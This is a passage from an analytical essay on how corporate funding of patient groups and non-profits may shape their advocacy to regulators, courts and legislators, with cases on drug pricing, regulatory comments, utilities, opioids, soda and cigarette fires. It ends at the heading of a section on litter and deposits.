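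Researchers do not seem to have filled this gap. In *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 articles published up to 2024, mainly from Europe and North America. Thirty discussed conflicts of interest between patient groups and the drug industry. The reviewers listed only one article, Lexchin's, on how the industry influences patient groups' role in decisions about paying for drugs.

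### Who pays under each remedy

US drug prices offer a more detailed case, because the available remedies make different people pay. Suppose a drug costs $1,000 a month and an insured patient makes a co-payment of a fifth of the price. This table uses invented figures to show how each remedy divides the cost.

| Situation | Patient pays | Insurer pays | Manufacturer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer does not cover the drug | $1,000, or goes without | $0 | $1,000, or nothing |
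| A rule makes the insurer cover it | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Coverage, and the manufacturer pays $150 of the co-payment | $50 | $800 | $850 |
| Coverage, and a law caps the co-payment at $50 | $50 | $950 | $1,000 |
| Coverage, and negotiation cuts the price to $600 | $120 | $480 | $600 |

The insurer passes its costs on to premium payers, or to taxpayers if it is a public programme such as Medicare, which covers older Americans and some people with disabilities. A coverage rule helps the manufacturer sell to patients who could not otherwise afford the drug. Help with co-payments costs the manufacturer $150 in this example, which is worth paying if the patient would otherwise stop taking the drug. A cap does not reduce the manufacturer's revenue unless the law makes it share the cost. Negotiation, the only producer-side remedy in the table, costs the manufacturer $400 a month for each patient.

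The patient in the example pays $120 after the negotiation and $50 under the cap. A group that thought only about its current members' bills could therefore prefer the cap, even if it had never received drug company money. People outside the group would pay for the cap through higher premiums or taxes. A legislature can also adopt both remedies, so that the patient pays $50, the insurer pays $550, and the manufacturer receives $600.

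Drug companies have often funded campaigns for drug coverage. *The creation of the health consumer* describes companies funding patient and consumer groups partly to press health plans to pay for costly new drugs. In Australia, 34 companies spent AU$34.5 million on 230 groups. *Pharmaceutical Industry Funding of Health Consumer Groups in Australia* compares these payments with the agenda of the committee that considers drugs for public reimbursement. Most sponsors of the best-funded groups had a drug under the committee's review for a condition that the sponsored group focused on.

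When a drug is judged not cost-effective, a patient group can press the insurer to cover it anyway or press the manufacturer to lower the price. In October 2011, Quebec's assessment institute advised the government not to pay for three lung cancer drugs because they were not cost-effective. A month later a patient group, Coalition Priorité Cancer, successfully lobbied the minister against this advice. According to Khabsa and colleagues, the coalition had money from 13 drug companies, including the makers of all three drugs, and sought about 60 to 65 percent of its budget that year from the industry. Its records showed that it persistently lobbied insurers to pay for cancer drugs, but contained no evidence that it tried to get manufacturers to lower their prices.

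A drug can fail a cost-effectiveness test because its price is too high for its benefit, so a large enough price cut might also have won coverage. The coalition apparently did not pursue one. Its heavy dependence on companies makes it plausible that they steered it, although they may simply have chosen a coalition that had always cared about access more than price. Patient groups do sometimes campaign on price. Fabbri and colleagues mention that HIV groups helped bring down the cost of HIV drugs by taking positions that the manufacturers did not share.

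### Medicare negotiation and the EPIC Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices for the first time. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of laws for Congress, expected this to save the government nearly $100 billion in the first six years of negotiated prices. Medicare must wait seven years after approval before it can negotiate the price of a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, and eleven years for a biologic, which is made from living cells. The new price takes effect about two years later.

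The proposed EPIC Act would make Medicare wait four years longer before negotiating the prices of small-molecule drugs. The drug lobby argues that small-molecule drugs and biologics should have the same waiting period. Knievel and Claypool (2026), in *Patient Groups, Big Pharma & Medicare Price Negotiation*, reply that small-molecule drugs usually face generic competition after 12 to 14 years, so patients would get the lower negotiated price for only a year or two, or never. They calculate that the longer wait would have excluded five of the first ten drugs selected for negotiation.

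Knievel and Claypool work for Public Citizen, which opposes the EPIC Act, and in their report they urge policymakers to reject it. They searched the websites of 74 organisations that had signed a letter supporting the bill, looking for company sponsors and partners. At least 54 had direct financial or partnership ties with drug companies, and 64 had funding from or affiliations with corporate interests of some kind. Public Citizen's *Patient Groups with Deep Ties to Big Pharma*, the press release for the report, gives these figures as 55 and 65.

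The method may miss ties that signatories never disclosed, since most of the groups need not name their corporate donors. It may also count sponsors that stopped paying years ago but are still listed on a group's website. The table of ties counts groups with dozens of drug-company sponsors the same as one whose only listed backer was Pfizer. It gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell which groups depended on the money.

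A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Of the 74 signatories, 54 (73 percent) took industry money, but that rate looks ordinary for patient groups. The median was 75 percent in the website surveys that Khabsa and colleagues reviewed, and the rate was 83 percent among McCoy's large US groups. In 2016, Claypool used a similar method to study groups that opposed a plan to reduce Medicare spending on drugs that doctors administer. He found industry funding at 110 of 147 groups, or 75 percent, but he also didn't check groups that hadn't opposed the plan.

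Knievel and Claypool's figures are compatible with funded groups being either more or less likely than others to sign the letter. Suppose 200 groups could have signed and 150 of them took drug-company money. If 54 of those 150 signed, and 20 of the other 50 did, the funded groups were slightly less likely to sign, at 36 percent against 40. If only 75 of the 200 took the money, the same numbers of signatures would mean that 72 percent of funded groups signed and only 16 percent of the others. Knievel and Claypool write that industry funding tends to make groups more sympathetic to industry positions, which may be true, but their study cannot test it.

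They found that the letter's organiser was the Global Coalition on Aging, whose members include Amgen, Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer. Several signatories do not represent patients, including a free-market think tank and the Healthcare Leadership Council, whose members include drug manufacturers and insurers. Whatever led each organisation to sign, companies could use the coalition to gather names for a remedy they wanted.

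Signing a letter takes almost none of a group's budget, so 74 signatures would hardly change the remedy share of delayed negotiation. The letter may still make delayed negotiation look well supported to legislators, even if few of the 74 groups would spend any money promoting that remedy.

### Groups that supported negotiation and groups that said nothing

The American Diabetes Association received $26.4 million from the drug industry between 2010 and 2022, according to KFF Health News, yet it supported Medicare drug price negotiation, which several drug companies have sued to stop. Donors therefore cannot count on a group's support even when a policy directly threatens their revenue. The association might have campaigned harder for negotiation without the money, but no one has shown that, and it says its partners have no influence on its policy decisions.

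Two other large charities took no position on negotiation. The American Heart Association received $64.1 million over the same period, and the American Cancer Society and its advocacy affiliate received a combined $23.1 million. After the House passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the cancer affiliate praised its cap on Medicare patients' drug costs and its tax credits for health insurance. The heart association also praised the tax credits, but neither group mentioned negotiation.

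The diabetes association took the position that companies disliked even though it received slightly more from them than the cancer society did, so the size of the gifts does not explain this difference. The cancer society might still have received a larger share of its income from companies, and income share is the better measure of dependence. Price may also be a more pressing concern for the diabetes association's members, because many people with diabetes need drugs every day for the rest of their lives.

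Lisa Lacasse, president of the cancer society's affiliate, told KFF Health News that it took no position on negotiation because the effect on access to cancer treatment and its affordability was unclear, whereas the cap had a proven benefit for patients. The distinction is reasonable because, as the table above shows, a cap lowers the patient's bill directly, while the benefit of negotiation depends on how far the price falls and how much of it the patient pays. A cancer charity might also fear that companies would develop fewer drugs if they expected to earn less from them.

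A charity that privately favoured negotiation but did not want to offend its donors could also have stayed silent. The public record of a single bill is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A researcher could check whether the charity had supported negotiation before it received large grants, or whether it had taken positions on other policies with equally uncertain effects. Comparing it with cancer groups that refuse company money would also help, though those groups probably differ in other ways. If they were just as silent, the money would be a less likely explanation.

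McCoy suggested to KFF Health News that companies probably choose organisations that already share most of their views on policy. If so, a group might be silent on negotiation because it never thought the issue important, without anyone having to discourage it. Even so, *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* warns that selective funding can drown out groups that are sceptical about a drug and its price.

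A company may also find a charity's silence more useful than its open support. A cancer charity that campaigned against lower drug prices would puzzle its members and damage the credibility that makes it valuable to the company. By saying nothing, it avoids a quarrel with either side. Congress passed drug price negotiation in 2022 without a public endorsement from the heart and cancer charities, so their silence did not decide the outcome. Silence could matter more for a less prominent bill such as the EPIC Act, when legislators might look to the cancer charity for guidance on cancer drugs and find advice only about what patients pay at the pharmacy.

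Many patient groups that take drug-company grants criticise high drug prices. Mike Tanglis, Public Citizen's research director, told KFF Health News that these groups seldom make it a priority to criticise the companies by name. High prices can therefore remain a prominent issue while the remedy that would cost manufacturers the most has fewer advocates. A researcher who counted only how often groups mentioned drug prices would miss this weaker support for the remedy.

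## How funded groups carry a donor's case to regulators and courts

After Congress passes a law, a federal agency often decides what the law requires in practice. A company that failed to stop the law may still persuade the agency to raise a threshold or add an exemption. The usual procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and typically gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency must consider the comments but need not follow them, and it publishes a discussion of them with the final rule. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, partly on the basis of comments they filed, so officials have a legal reason to read the comments.

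Non-profits can lend a company credibility with regulators, much as patient groups do for drug companies. A bank's complaint about a lending rule is more believable if a charity for poor borrowers makes it too. Companies also gain from varied allies. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*. He found that committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented a wider range of interests than its opponents did. This mattered more than the number of groups or the money they spent. Lorenz suggests that committee chairs treat a varied coalition as a sign of broad support. Agency officials may reason the same way, though he did not study them.

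*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes how, when AT&T sought approval to merge with T-Mobile, the telecommunications regulator received letters of support from a homeless shelter in Louisiana, an employment agency in Michigan and the gay rights group GLAAD. All three had received grants from AT&T's foundation, and none mentioned the money in its letter. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the press reported the endorsement and the funding.

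### Grants and comments on the same rule

To find out how common such cases are, Bertrand and colleagues started with 1,397 companies that appeared on the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 lists between 1995 and 2016. Many had charitable foundations, whose tax forms list every grant above $5,000. The economists matched these grants to comments that organisations filed between 2003 and 2016 on regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect public comments. They found that 892 of the companies and about 11,000 of the non-profits that received grants had commented at least once. The data omit companies' direct gifts and gifts from executives, which leave no comparable public record.

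A drug company and a diabetes charity may often comment on the same health rules, and the company may also fund the charity, simply because both care about diabetes. To allow for such shared interests, the economists compared each pair of company and grantee with itself in other years:

C_fgt = β × D_fgt + δ_fg + δ_t + ε_fgt

Here C_fgt is 1 if firm f and grantee g commented on the same rule in year t, and 0 otherwise. D_fgt is 1 if the firm gave the grantee money in that year or the year before, and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect δ_fg accounts for how often that pair usually comments on the same rule, and δ_t accounts for anything that affected all pairs in a given year. ε_fgt is the variation left unexplained. The coefficient of interest, β, is the extra chance of commenting on the same rule when there was a recent grant.

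In an average year, 1.75 of every 1,000 possible pairs commented on the same rule. The estimated effect of a recent grant depends heavily on the comparison used.

| What the comparison allows for | Extra pairs commenting together after a recent grant, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The year only | 11.7 |
| The year, and how active each firm and grantee usually is | 7.3 |
| The year, and how often that pair usually comments together | 1.3 |
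| The pair's usual habits, and how active the firm and the grantee were that year | 0.8 |

The economists' headline result is their preferred estimate, in the third row, which is an increase of 1.3 on an average of 1.75, or 76 percent. The strictest comparison, in the last row, gives an increase of 46 percent. In that comparison, grants made in the year after a comment had no link to commenting, which is evidence against the idea that companies mostly pay for comments afterwards.

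Almost nine-tenths of the raw association between grants and shared commenting disappears once the economists compare each pair of company and non-profit with itself over time. Most of the association therefore reflects lasting relationships between companies and non-profits with similar concerns, as selection would predict. The fixed effects may also hide some influence, however. If a company gives to a group every year and the group defers to it every year, the comparison misses that influence because neither the giving nor the deference changes.

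The 76 percent figure can also exaggerate the effect of one grant, because the average of 1.75 includes millions of pairs with nothing in common. According to the first row of the table, pairs with a recent grant comment together about 13 times per 1,000. If a grant adds 1.3 to what would otherwise be about 12, the rise is roughly a tenth. This estimate is rough, since pairs whose grants come and go may comment together less often than pairs with a steady donor.

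The figure of 3 to 5.5 times in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary includes grants made in any year from 2003 to 2016, whether before or after the comments were filed, so it is weaker evidence that the money came first.

Even a modest effect could matter, because the practice is widespread. About 10 percent of the average company's comments had a companion comment from a group it had recently funded. The links were stronger on rules that attracted many comments, where a company might have more reason to seek allies.

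### How similar the comments were

Two organisations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, so the economists also compared the text. They used a method called latent semantic analysis, which turns each comment into a list of numbers based on its words and gives more weight to words that few documents contain. The similarity of two comments is the cosine of the angle between their lists, x and y:

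similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

In a simplified version with only two words, suppose a bank's comment uses "deposit" three times and "default" once, while a charity's uses "deposit" once and "default" three times. The similarity of the two comments is 0.6. If the charity instead uses each word twice, the similarity rises to 0.89, and comments with identical words score 1.

After a recent grant, the comments of a company and its grantee were 6.1 percent of a standard deviation more alike than usual for that pair. If similarity scores followed a bell curve, this would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. When the economists compared companies in the same industry, non-profits of the same type and rules from the same agency, the increase was 3.2 percent of a standard deviation and equally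 uncertain. The evidence that grants change the wording of comments is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are associated with more commenting.

Similar wording can also express opposite views, since a charity that praises a deposit requirement may use nearly the same words as a bank that attacks it. To check for this, Bertrand and colleagues measured the share of negative words in each comment, using a list developed for financial documents. Companies and their recent grantees differed in tone about as much as other pairs did. The economists conclude that the similar wording is unlikely to hide systematic disagreement.

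The test doesn't show that grants brought the two sides closer together, either, and it would miss some important disagreements. If an environmental group called a pollution limit dangerously weak and a refinery called it ruinously strict, the test could score both comments as equally negative.

### What agencies did with the comments

The last part of the study compares companies' comments with the agency's published discussion of the final rule. Among companies that commented on the same rule, the discussion more closely reflected a company's comment when a group the company had recently funded also commented. The difference was 16 percent of a standard deviation, equivalent to moving an average company from the 50th to about the 56th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve. Adjusting for how much each company spent on lobbying the agency barely changed the result.

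Agencies also named these companies 33 percent more often. This result comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters. When the economists included all agencies, the estimates were much smaller and sometimes not statistically significant.

One example is the Volcker Rule, which restricted speculative trading by banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Wells Fargo complained that regulators would have to judge its trades one transaction at a time. The Black Economic Council, which Wells Fargo had recently funded, also commented that the rule was too complex. To ease such concerns, the regulators replaced "purchase or sale" in the final version with a reference to the trading desk's overall position. This kept the remedy in place but changed how it worked. Other commenters had made the same complaint, so the council's comment may have made no difference.

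Bertrand and colleagues claim only that the company got more of the regulator's attention, since an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it. A company that cares strongly about a rule may also write a better comment, hold more private meetings and recruit more allies. Adjusting for lobbying expenditure helps account for these efforts, but the records show only which agency a company lobbied, not how hard it lobbied on each rule.

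### Comments for sale, or comments facilitation

Bertrand and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these patterns. Under "comments for sale" (steering), a non-profit changes what it tells the regulator in return for money. Under "comments facilitation" (selection), the company finds a non-profit that already agrees with it and gives it the means to say so.

Bertrand and colleagues lean towards the first reading because the comments became more alike than was usual for the same pair. Selection alone could explain this only if a company funded a group just before the two happened to agree unusually closely, and the economists doubt that companies can target donations so precisely. But they also report that large companies keep specialists in Washington who monitor agencies daily and organise allies before a rule appears. Such specialists might well know which group to fund and when.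 A group that plans to work on a rule could also ask a sympathetic company for money.

In the working-paper version of *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) say they cannot rule out that a group's own views changed at about the time of the grant. They also looked for "hush money", meaning grants that keep critics quiet. The link between grants and shared commenting was strongest in the areas where a group usually commented, the opposite of what they would expect if companies mostly paid experts to stay silent. This test is indirect because no database records the comments that groups decided not to file.

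A group could also influence its donor. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for access to credit in minority communities. The next year both objected to a proposed rule on mortgage lending, warning that it would keep people from getting loans. Greenlining's chief executive told Chicago Booth that funding had never influenced the group's advocacy, and that it saw similar comments from banks as evidence of its own success. The similarity score cannot test this claim, because it would be the same whichever side influenced the other.

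Leaders of patient groups also seldom report pressure. In the national survey by Rose and colleagues, fewer than 8 percent of respondents said their group felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests, according to ProPublica's *Pharma money reaches guideline writers, patient groups, doctors on Twitter*. Nearly 14 percent said their group had turned down a gift over concerns about conflicts of interest. But leaders may be reluctant to admit to pressure.

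Bertrand and colleagues argue that grants can mislead regulators even if every comment is sincere. Suppose 20 non-profits agree with a company about a rule and 20 disagree, but only two on each side can afford to comment. If the company pays for eight more of its allies to comment, the agency receives ten comments supporting the company's position and two opposing it. An official who does not know about the grants may think that non-profits favour the company's position by five to one, when they are evenly divided.

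An official who knew about the grants could ignore the eight comments when judging how much support the company had, but still use any evidence in them. A company may prefer that officials not know about its grants. In a 2010 email about funding outside advocates, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information.

Rulemaking is not a vote, so the value of eight extra comments depends on whether they contain facts the agency needs. A grant could improve the rule if it allowed people with relevant experience to describe a problem that nobody else had noticed. Bertrand and colleagues measured the comments' content only by vocabulary and tone. They did not record whether a group asked for a ban, a weaker standard or a longer deadline, so their results can't show how much grants change the prominence of any particular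 remedy.

### Power companies and the NAACP

Bertrand and colleagues describe several cases involving local branches of the NAACP that offer more direct evidence about motives. NAACP Florida received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. The donations doubled in 2014, when the utility was pressing state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year, NAACP Florida filed comments that supported the utility and repeated its lobbying material word for word.

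The regulators cited those comments when they ruled for the utilities and cut the efficiency goals by 90 percent. The organisation's director later said it had been clear that the group had to support the utility's position to get the money. This admission is much stronger evidence than the timing alone that the utility steered the organisation. The organisation represents poorer households, so it could have had its own worries about the cost of solar subsidies, but it would not have needed the utility's exact words to express them.

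An NAACP branch in St. Louis, by contrast, criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. The coal company Peabody, a frequent donor, then stopped giving. When asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends", according to the NAACP. Peabody had not controlled the branch's position, but the loss of the grant could have discouraged other branches from speaking out.

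The NAACP's national office responded in 2019 with a paper warning local branches about how energy companies try to win over non-profits. The warning addressed a weakness specific to organisations with many branches. A small branch may badly need a grant that the national organisation could easily do without, but a regulator who sees the NAACP's name on the branch's comment may treat it as the view of the whole organisation.

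The timing of a donation in Ohio also suggests that the donor steered a group's position. Members of a Cleveland church marched against a plan by the utility FirstEnergy, and the church's leader voiced concerns about it. In 2016 FirstEnergy's foundation gave the church $100,000, and the same year its leader was the first to sign a letter from local clergy supporting the plan. He may have changed his mind for other reasons.

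Many of these utility cases come from the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog funded by charities that support action on climate change, or from journalists looking for abuses. The cases show that companies sometimes steer the groups they fund, but not how often, because a branch that took a grant and carried on as before would be unlikely to make the news.

### Opioid makers and the CDC's guideline

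Researchers can compare what groups ask for when many of them respond to one clear proposal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sought comments on a draft of its 2016 guideline, which discouraged doctors from prescribing opioids for chronic pain in people without cancer. Dora Lin and colleagues examined the comments of 158 organisations, including doctors' associations and patient groups. They searched websites, annual reports and tax returns for evidence of funding from opioid makers, without knowing which position each organisation had taken, according to Healio's *Comments on proposed CDC guidelines lack transparency for conflicts of interest* (2017).

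About 80 percent of the organisations supported the guideline, though most supporters wanted changes. Support was 62 percent among the 45 that had received money from opioid makers. These percentages imply that about 28 of the 45 supported it, compared with about 99 of the other 113, or 88 percent. These 45 made up a little over a quarter of the sample but more than half of the 31 opponents. None of them mentioned the money in its comment, and the CDC had not asked them to.

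The gap is large, but most of the funded groups backed a proposal that threatened their donors' sales, so they did not act as a bloc. Selection could also explain much of the gap, as it could among the patient groups alone. Caleb Alexander, the study's senior author, acknowledged that it "was not designed for causal inference" in an interview with Pat Anson for a pain patients' news site. In *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study*, Anson objected that the researchers counted a gift of any size as a conflict, and pointed out that one of them, Andrew Kolodny, had founded a group that helped draft the guideline. Alexander and Kolodny had themselves written to the CDC in support of it. Their views don't change the counts, and if the researchers who looked for financial ties did not know who supported the guideline, they could not have favoured its supporters.

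The American Cancer Society's advocacy affiliate took no position on Medicare price negotiation but opposed this guideline outright. Its corporate supporters in 2015 included the opioid makers Purdue, Endo and Johnson & Johnson, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. A former lobbyist for the affiliate said it feared cancer patients would lose access to their medicines, even though the guideline was not about cancer pain.

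The broader fear that doctors would overreact turned out to be reasonable. O'Reilly reports in *How the CDC's opioid prescribing guidance went astray* that three of the people who wrote the guideline later said others had applied their advice too rigidly and cut patients' doses too abruptly. A group could have opposed the guideline for good reasons whether or not opioid makers funded it. The funding may still have affected how many such groups could afford to comment.

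### Patient groups in Canada's drug reviews

Canada's advisers on drug coverage, unlike the CDC, require patient groups to declare their ties to companies. Lexchin examined 372 submissions from 93 groups and found that 87 percent declared ties to drug companies. Groups wanted public plans to pay for new drugs whether or not they received money from the makers. Their positions were less uniform in two smaller sets of cases in his study.

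In the first, groups responded to preliminary recommendations on cancer drugs. Groups with money from a drug's maker disagreed in 17 of 19 cases when the reviewers proposed not to fund the drug, but in only 3 of 51 when they proposed to fund it, with or without conditions. The funded groups took their donors' side when a drug was at risk, but cancer patients might object to a refusal just as strongly without the money. Lexchin had only ten responses from groups with no tie to the maker, too few for a comparison.

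The second set concerns near-copies of biologic drugs, which rival companies sell after the original. The maker of the original drug stands to lose if public plans cover the near-copy. Of 20 submissions, 18 came from groups with money from the original maker, and only three of those were positive about the near-copy. Groups had been positive in 90 percent of their submissions about other drugs. Steering would produce this pattern, but patients who were doing well on the original drug may also have worried about having to switch. The two submissions from groups without the original maker's money were both positive, but two are too few to decide between the explanations.

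Until September 2017, the cancer-drug reviewers did not accept submissions from groups that depended on a single company or got more than half of their operating funds from one. The study may therefore have missed some of the groups that donors could most easily influence. Lexchin also relied on the ties that groups declared and did not search for others. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* cites UK research that found that groups reported fewer payments than their donors did.

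### The New York soda case

Funded groups can support a donor's case in court by filing amicus briefs, which are arguments from organisations that are not parties to the lawsuit. In the 2010s New York City tried to limit the size of sugary drinks that certain businesses could sell, a producer-side remedy that the soft-drink industry opposed. Two non-profits, the local chapter of the NAACP and the Hispanic Federation, filed briefs arguing that the limit would fall disproportionately on ethnic and racial minorities. Bertrand and colleagues note that both had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

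The judge cited the briefs when he struck down the limit. This ties the advocacy to the fate of a remedy more closely than the similarity scores do, because a named group opposed a specific policy that then failed. Still, a judge can cite an argument without relying on it, and the companies' own objections might have been enough to win the case. The groups may also have believed what they wrote, since their members included people who ran small shops or bought large drinks. If so, the money might have helped them file briefs they already wanted to file, but the judge would still have heard the industry's conclusion from organisations that seemed to have no stake in soda sales.

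## When industry-funded campaigns ask consumers to change

In the New York case, groups with soft-drink industry funding argued against a producer-side remedy. Companies also fund campaigns for a different remedy, usually one that lets them keep selling the same product. Often this is a consumer-side remedy, such as teaching people to take more care. Tobacco, soft-drink and packaging companies all funded such campaigns while legislators were considering rules for their products, and in all three industries those rules progressed slowly for years. It is harder to establish how much of the delay the money caused.

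### Cigarette fires

In the mid-1980s, cigarette fires killed 1,500 to 2,000 Americans a year, about 30 percent of all fire deaths, as Myron Levin reported in 1987 for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. A cigarette dropped on a sofa could smoulder for half an hour or more, because manufacturers designed cigarettes to keep burning between puffs. Smokers could prevent these fires by being more careful. Cigarette makers could sell a cigarette that went out when nobody was smoking it, and furniture makers could build sofas that were harder to set alight.

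The furniture remedy regulates producers, but it applies to furniture makers rather than the tobacco companies whose cigarettes start the fires. Tobacco companies could therefore support it at no cost to themselves. They resisted changing cigarettes because smokers might dislike the taste, and because a safer cigarette might help fire victims sue over the older ones.

In public, the companies said nobody could make an acceptable fire-safe cigarette. But in 1982 an official at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote in an internal memo that "the technology does exist", according to the San Jose Mercury News' *Fire-Safe Cigarettes Hit A Wall* (1998). Around the same time, the industry's public relations consultants proposed that it court the fire service and present itself as "part of the solution".

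The Tobacco Institute spent millions of dollars on this plan. It gave grants to more than 100 city fire departments and nearly every important national fire organisation, and lobbied to protect the federal fire agency from budget cuts. Some of the money did good. Milwaukee's fire department bought smoke alarms for poor households, and the San Francisco department received a Chinese-language television advertisement for smoke detectors.

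The teaching materials were less even-handed. The instructor's manual for one programme gave the yearly deaths and injuries from cooking fires but no figures for smoking fires. It blamed "careless smoking" and called it one of the leading causes of fire deaths, though it was the leading cause.

Meanwhile, the industry supported further research instead of a standard. With its backing, Congress ordered a study of fire-safe cigarettes in 1984, and state legislators agreed to put their own bills on hold until the study was finished. In 1987 the study group concluded that such cigarettes were technically feasible and might be commercially feasible.

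The industry's closest ally was the National Association of State Fire Marshals, which represented the senior fire official in each state. Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012) traced the relationship for the *Chicago Tribune*, using documents that tobacco companies released after settling lawsuits. Peter Sparber, a former Tobacco Institute vice president, helped organise the association in 1989 and became its volunteer legislative consultant. For several years the institute secretly paid him $200 an hour for this work. One of the marshals' first official acts was to endorse a tobacco-backed bill for another study over a rival bill that would have required changes to cigarettes. In 1992, with Sparber's help, they asked for federal rules on flame-retardant furniture.

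Tom Brace, a founding member, told the *Tribune* that the marshals made their own decisions after "some hot debates", though he regretted taking the money. California had adopted a furniture rule in 1975 because decades of attempts to regulate cigarettes had failed, and a fire marshal could have independently preferred furniture rules for the same reason. But Brace said he did not know in the early years that the institute was paying Sparber, their adviser, and marshals who did not know this could hardly have allowed for it when weighing his advice.

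This is hard to call steering in the strict sense, because a new association had no earlier position to abandon. There is better evidence of steering elsewhere in the fire service. In 1989 a Tobacco Institute executive told the heads of the cigarette companies that "many of our former adversaries in the fire service" now defended them. But he was reporting to the people who paid for the programme, so he had a reason to exaggerate its success.

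Other fire officials took the money without changing their position. San Francisco's fire department told the institute that a grant would not stop it from campaigning for fire-safe cigarettes, and received one anyway. The industry did not need every group's support. According to the San Jose Mercury News, its grants divided the people whom legislators consulted about fires, including when a New York bill for fire-safe cigarettes failed in 1997.

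The fire service later united behind the cigarette remedy. *From strange bedfellows to natural allies* examines how the tobacco industry and others competed for the support of fire organisations, including firefighters' unions, and urges tobacco-control advocates to work with these organisations on state laws. In 2006 the National Fire Protection Association, which had taken Tobacco Institute money in the 1980s, began coordinating a coalition of fire, health and consumer groups. The coalition asked tobacco companies to sell only fire-safe cigarettes (FireRescue1, *Fire Service, Health, and Consumer Organizations Ask Tobacco Companies*). By March 2010 all 50 states had passed laws requiring them (ISHN, *Final state passes fire-safe cigarette legislation*, 2010).

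The Tobacco Institute had closed in 1999 under a legal settlement, so the change fits the idea that its grants had held fire groups back. It also fits other explanations. For example, Philip Morris said it had spent more than a decade developing a fire-safe cigarette that smokers would buy, and a workable product would have made the laws easier to support.

The tobacco industry had helped build support for flame-retardant furniture, and the state fire marshals kept pressing for it after the industry lost interest. By then Sparber was working for the makers of flame retardants, who wanted to protect their market. The three largest makers also funded Citizens for Fire Safety, which took in about $17 million between 2008 and 2010 and spent most of its money on lobbying and politics.

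### Soft drinks and exercise

Coca-Cola and PepsiCo gave money to nearly 100 prominent US health groups over about five years, according to SEJ's *Coke and Pepsi Give Millions to Public Health, Then Lobby Against It*, which summarises a study by Daniel Aaron and Michael Siegel. During the study period, the two companies lobbied against 29 public health bills meant to reduce soda consumption or improve nutrition, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Were soda company donations to health groups a conflict of interest?*. These counts do not show what the groups would have asked for without the money.

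The charity Save the Children is a better test because it changed its position publicly. In 2010 it supported campaigns for soda taxes in Mississippi, New Mexico, Washington State, Philadelphia and Washington, DC, while its executives were seeking a major grant from Coca-Cola. That October it surprised other campaigners by ending this work, according to the *New York Times* article *Save the Children Breaks with Soda Tax Effort* (Neuman, 2010).

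Carolyn Miles, the charity's chief operating officer, called the issue "too controversial". She denied that the Coca-Cola talks or a $5 million grant from PepsiCo had influenced the decision, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2010). The charity also said that its corporate donors did not pressure it.

PepsiCo's grant explains the charity's decision to stop campaigning less well than the Coca-Cola talks do. Medical Xpress (2016) dates the grant to 2009, so the charity would have done much of its campaigning after PepsiCo had paid. During the Coca-Cola talks, it still had something to gain by stopping. Miles could also have been telling the truth about pressure, because executives who wanted a grant could guess what would offend the company without being told. But a soda tax may have upset other supporters, and a charity that mostly runs health and education programmes had reason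 to avoid a political fight. The timing makes it likely that industry funding steered the charity, but only its internal records could settle the question.

Coca-Cola's own records reveal more about its intentions. The company funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who emphasised exercise in the debate on obesity. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio et al., 2018) found that the company saw the network as a "weapon" to "change the conversation" about obesity and planned to present it as an "honest broker". The network closed in 2015 after press reports about its funding, so it may have done Coca-Cola's reputation more harm than good.

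Coca-Cola promoted the same message through conferences. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) examined emails between a Coca-Cola vice-president and prominent public health researchers about the 2012 and 2014 congresses. It found that Coca-Cola discussed topics with researchers it sponsored, in an effort to shift blame for obesity from its products to inactivity and individual choice. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in Spain, 70 percent of articles published by Coca-Cola-funded health organisations focused on inactivity instead of sugar. Without a comparison with unfunded organisations, this percentage doesn't show whether funding affected the focus, since a society of exercise scientists would write about inactivity regardless of its funding.

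Before Coca-Cola gave it $1 million in 2003, the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry said that frequent consumption of sugar in any drink "can be a significant factor" in tooth decay. Afterwards, its president said that the evidence was "not clear on the exact role" of soft drinks. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* presents this as a change of policy that Coca-Cola bought. But the two statements are compatible, because a drink can contribute to decay even if its exact role is uncertain. The gift may still have encouraged the president to stress the uncertainty.

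Some of these gifts paid for work that was valuable in itself. In an interview with Medical Xpress, the dietitian Keith-Thomas Ayoob defended industry money that benefits consumers, for example by helping people manage diabetes. A clinic can offer such help without taking a position on a tax.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review overstates the role of industry-funded non-profits when it presents campaigns for soda taxes and similar rules as having lost momentum when those non-profits spoke out against them. The companies were also lobbying and advertising heavily themselves. The idea of a soda tax survived, and Philadelphia, where Save the Children had once campaigned, adopted a drinks tax in 2016.

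### Litter, recycling and deposits

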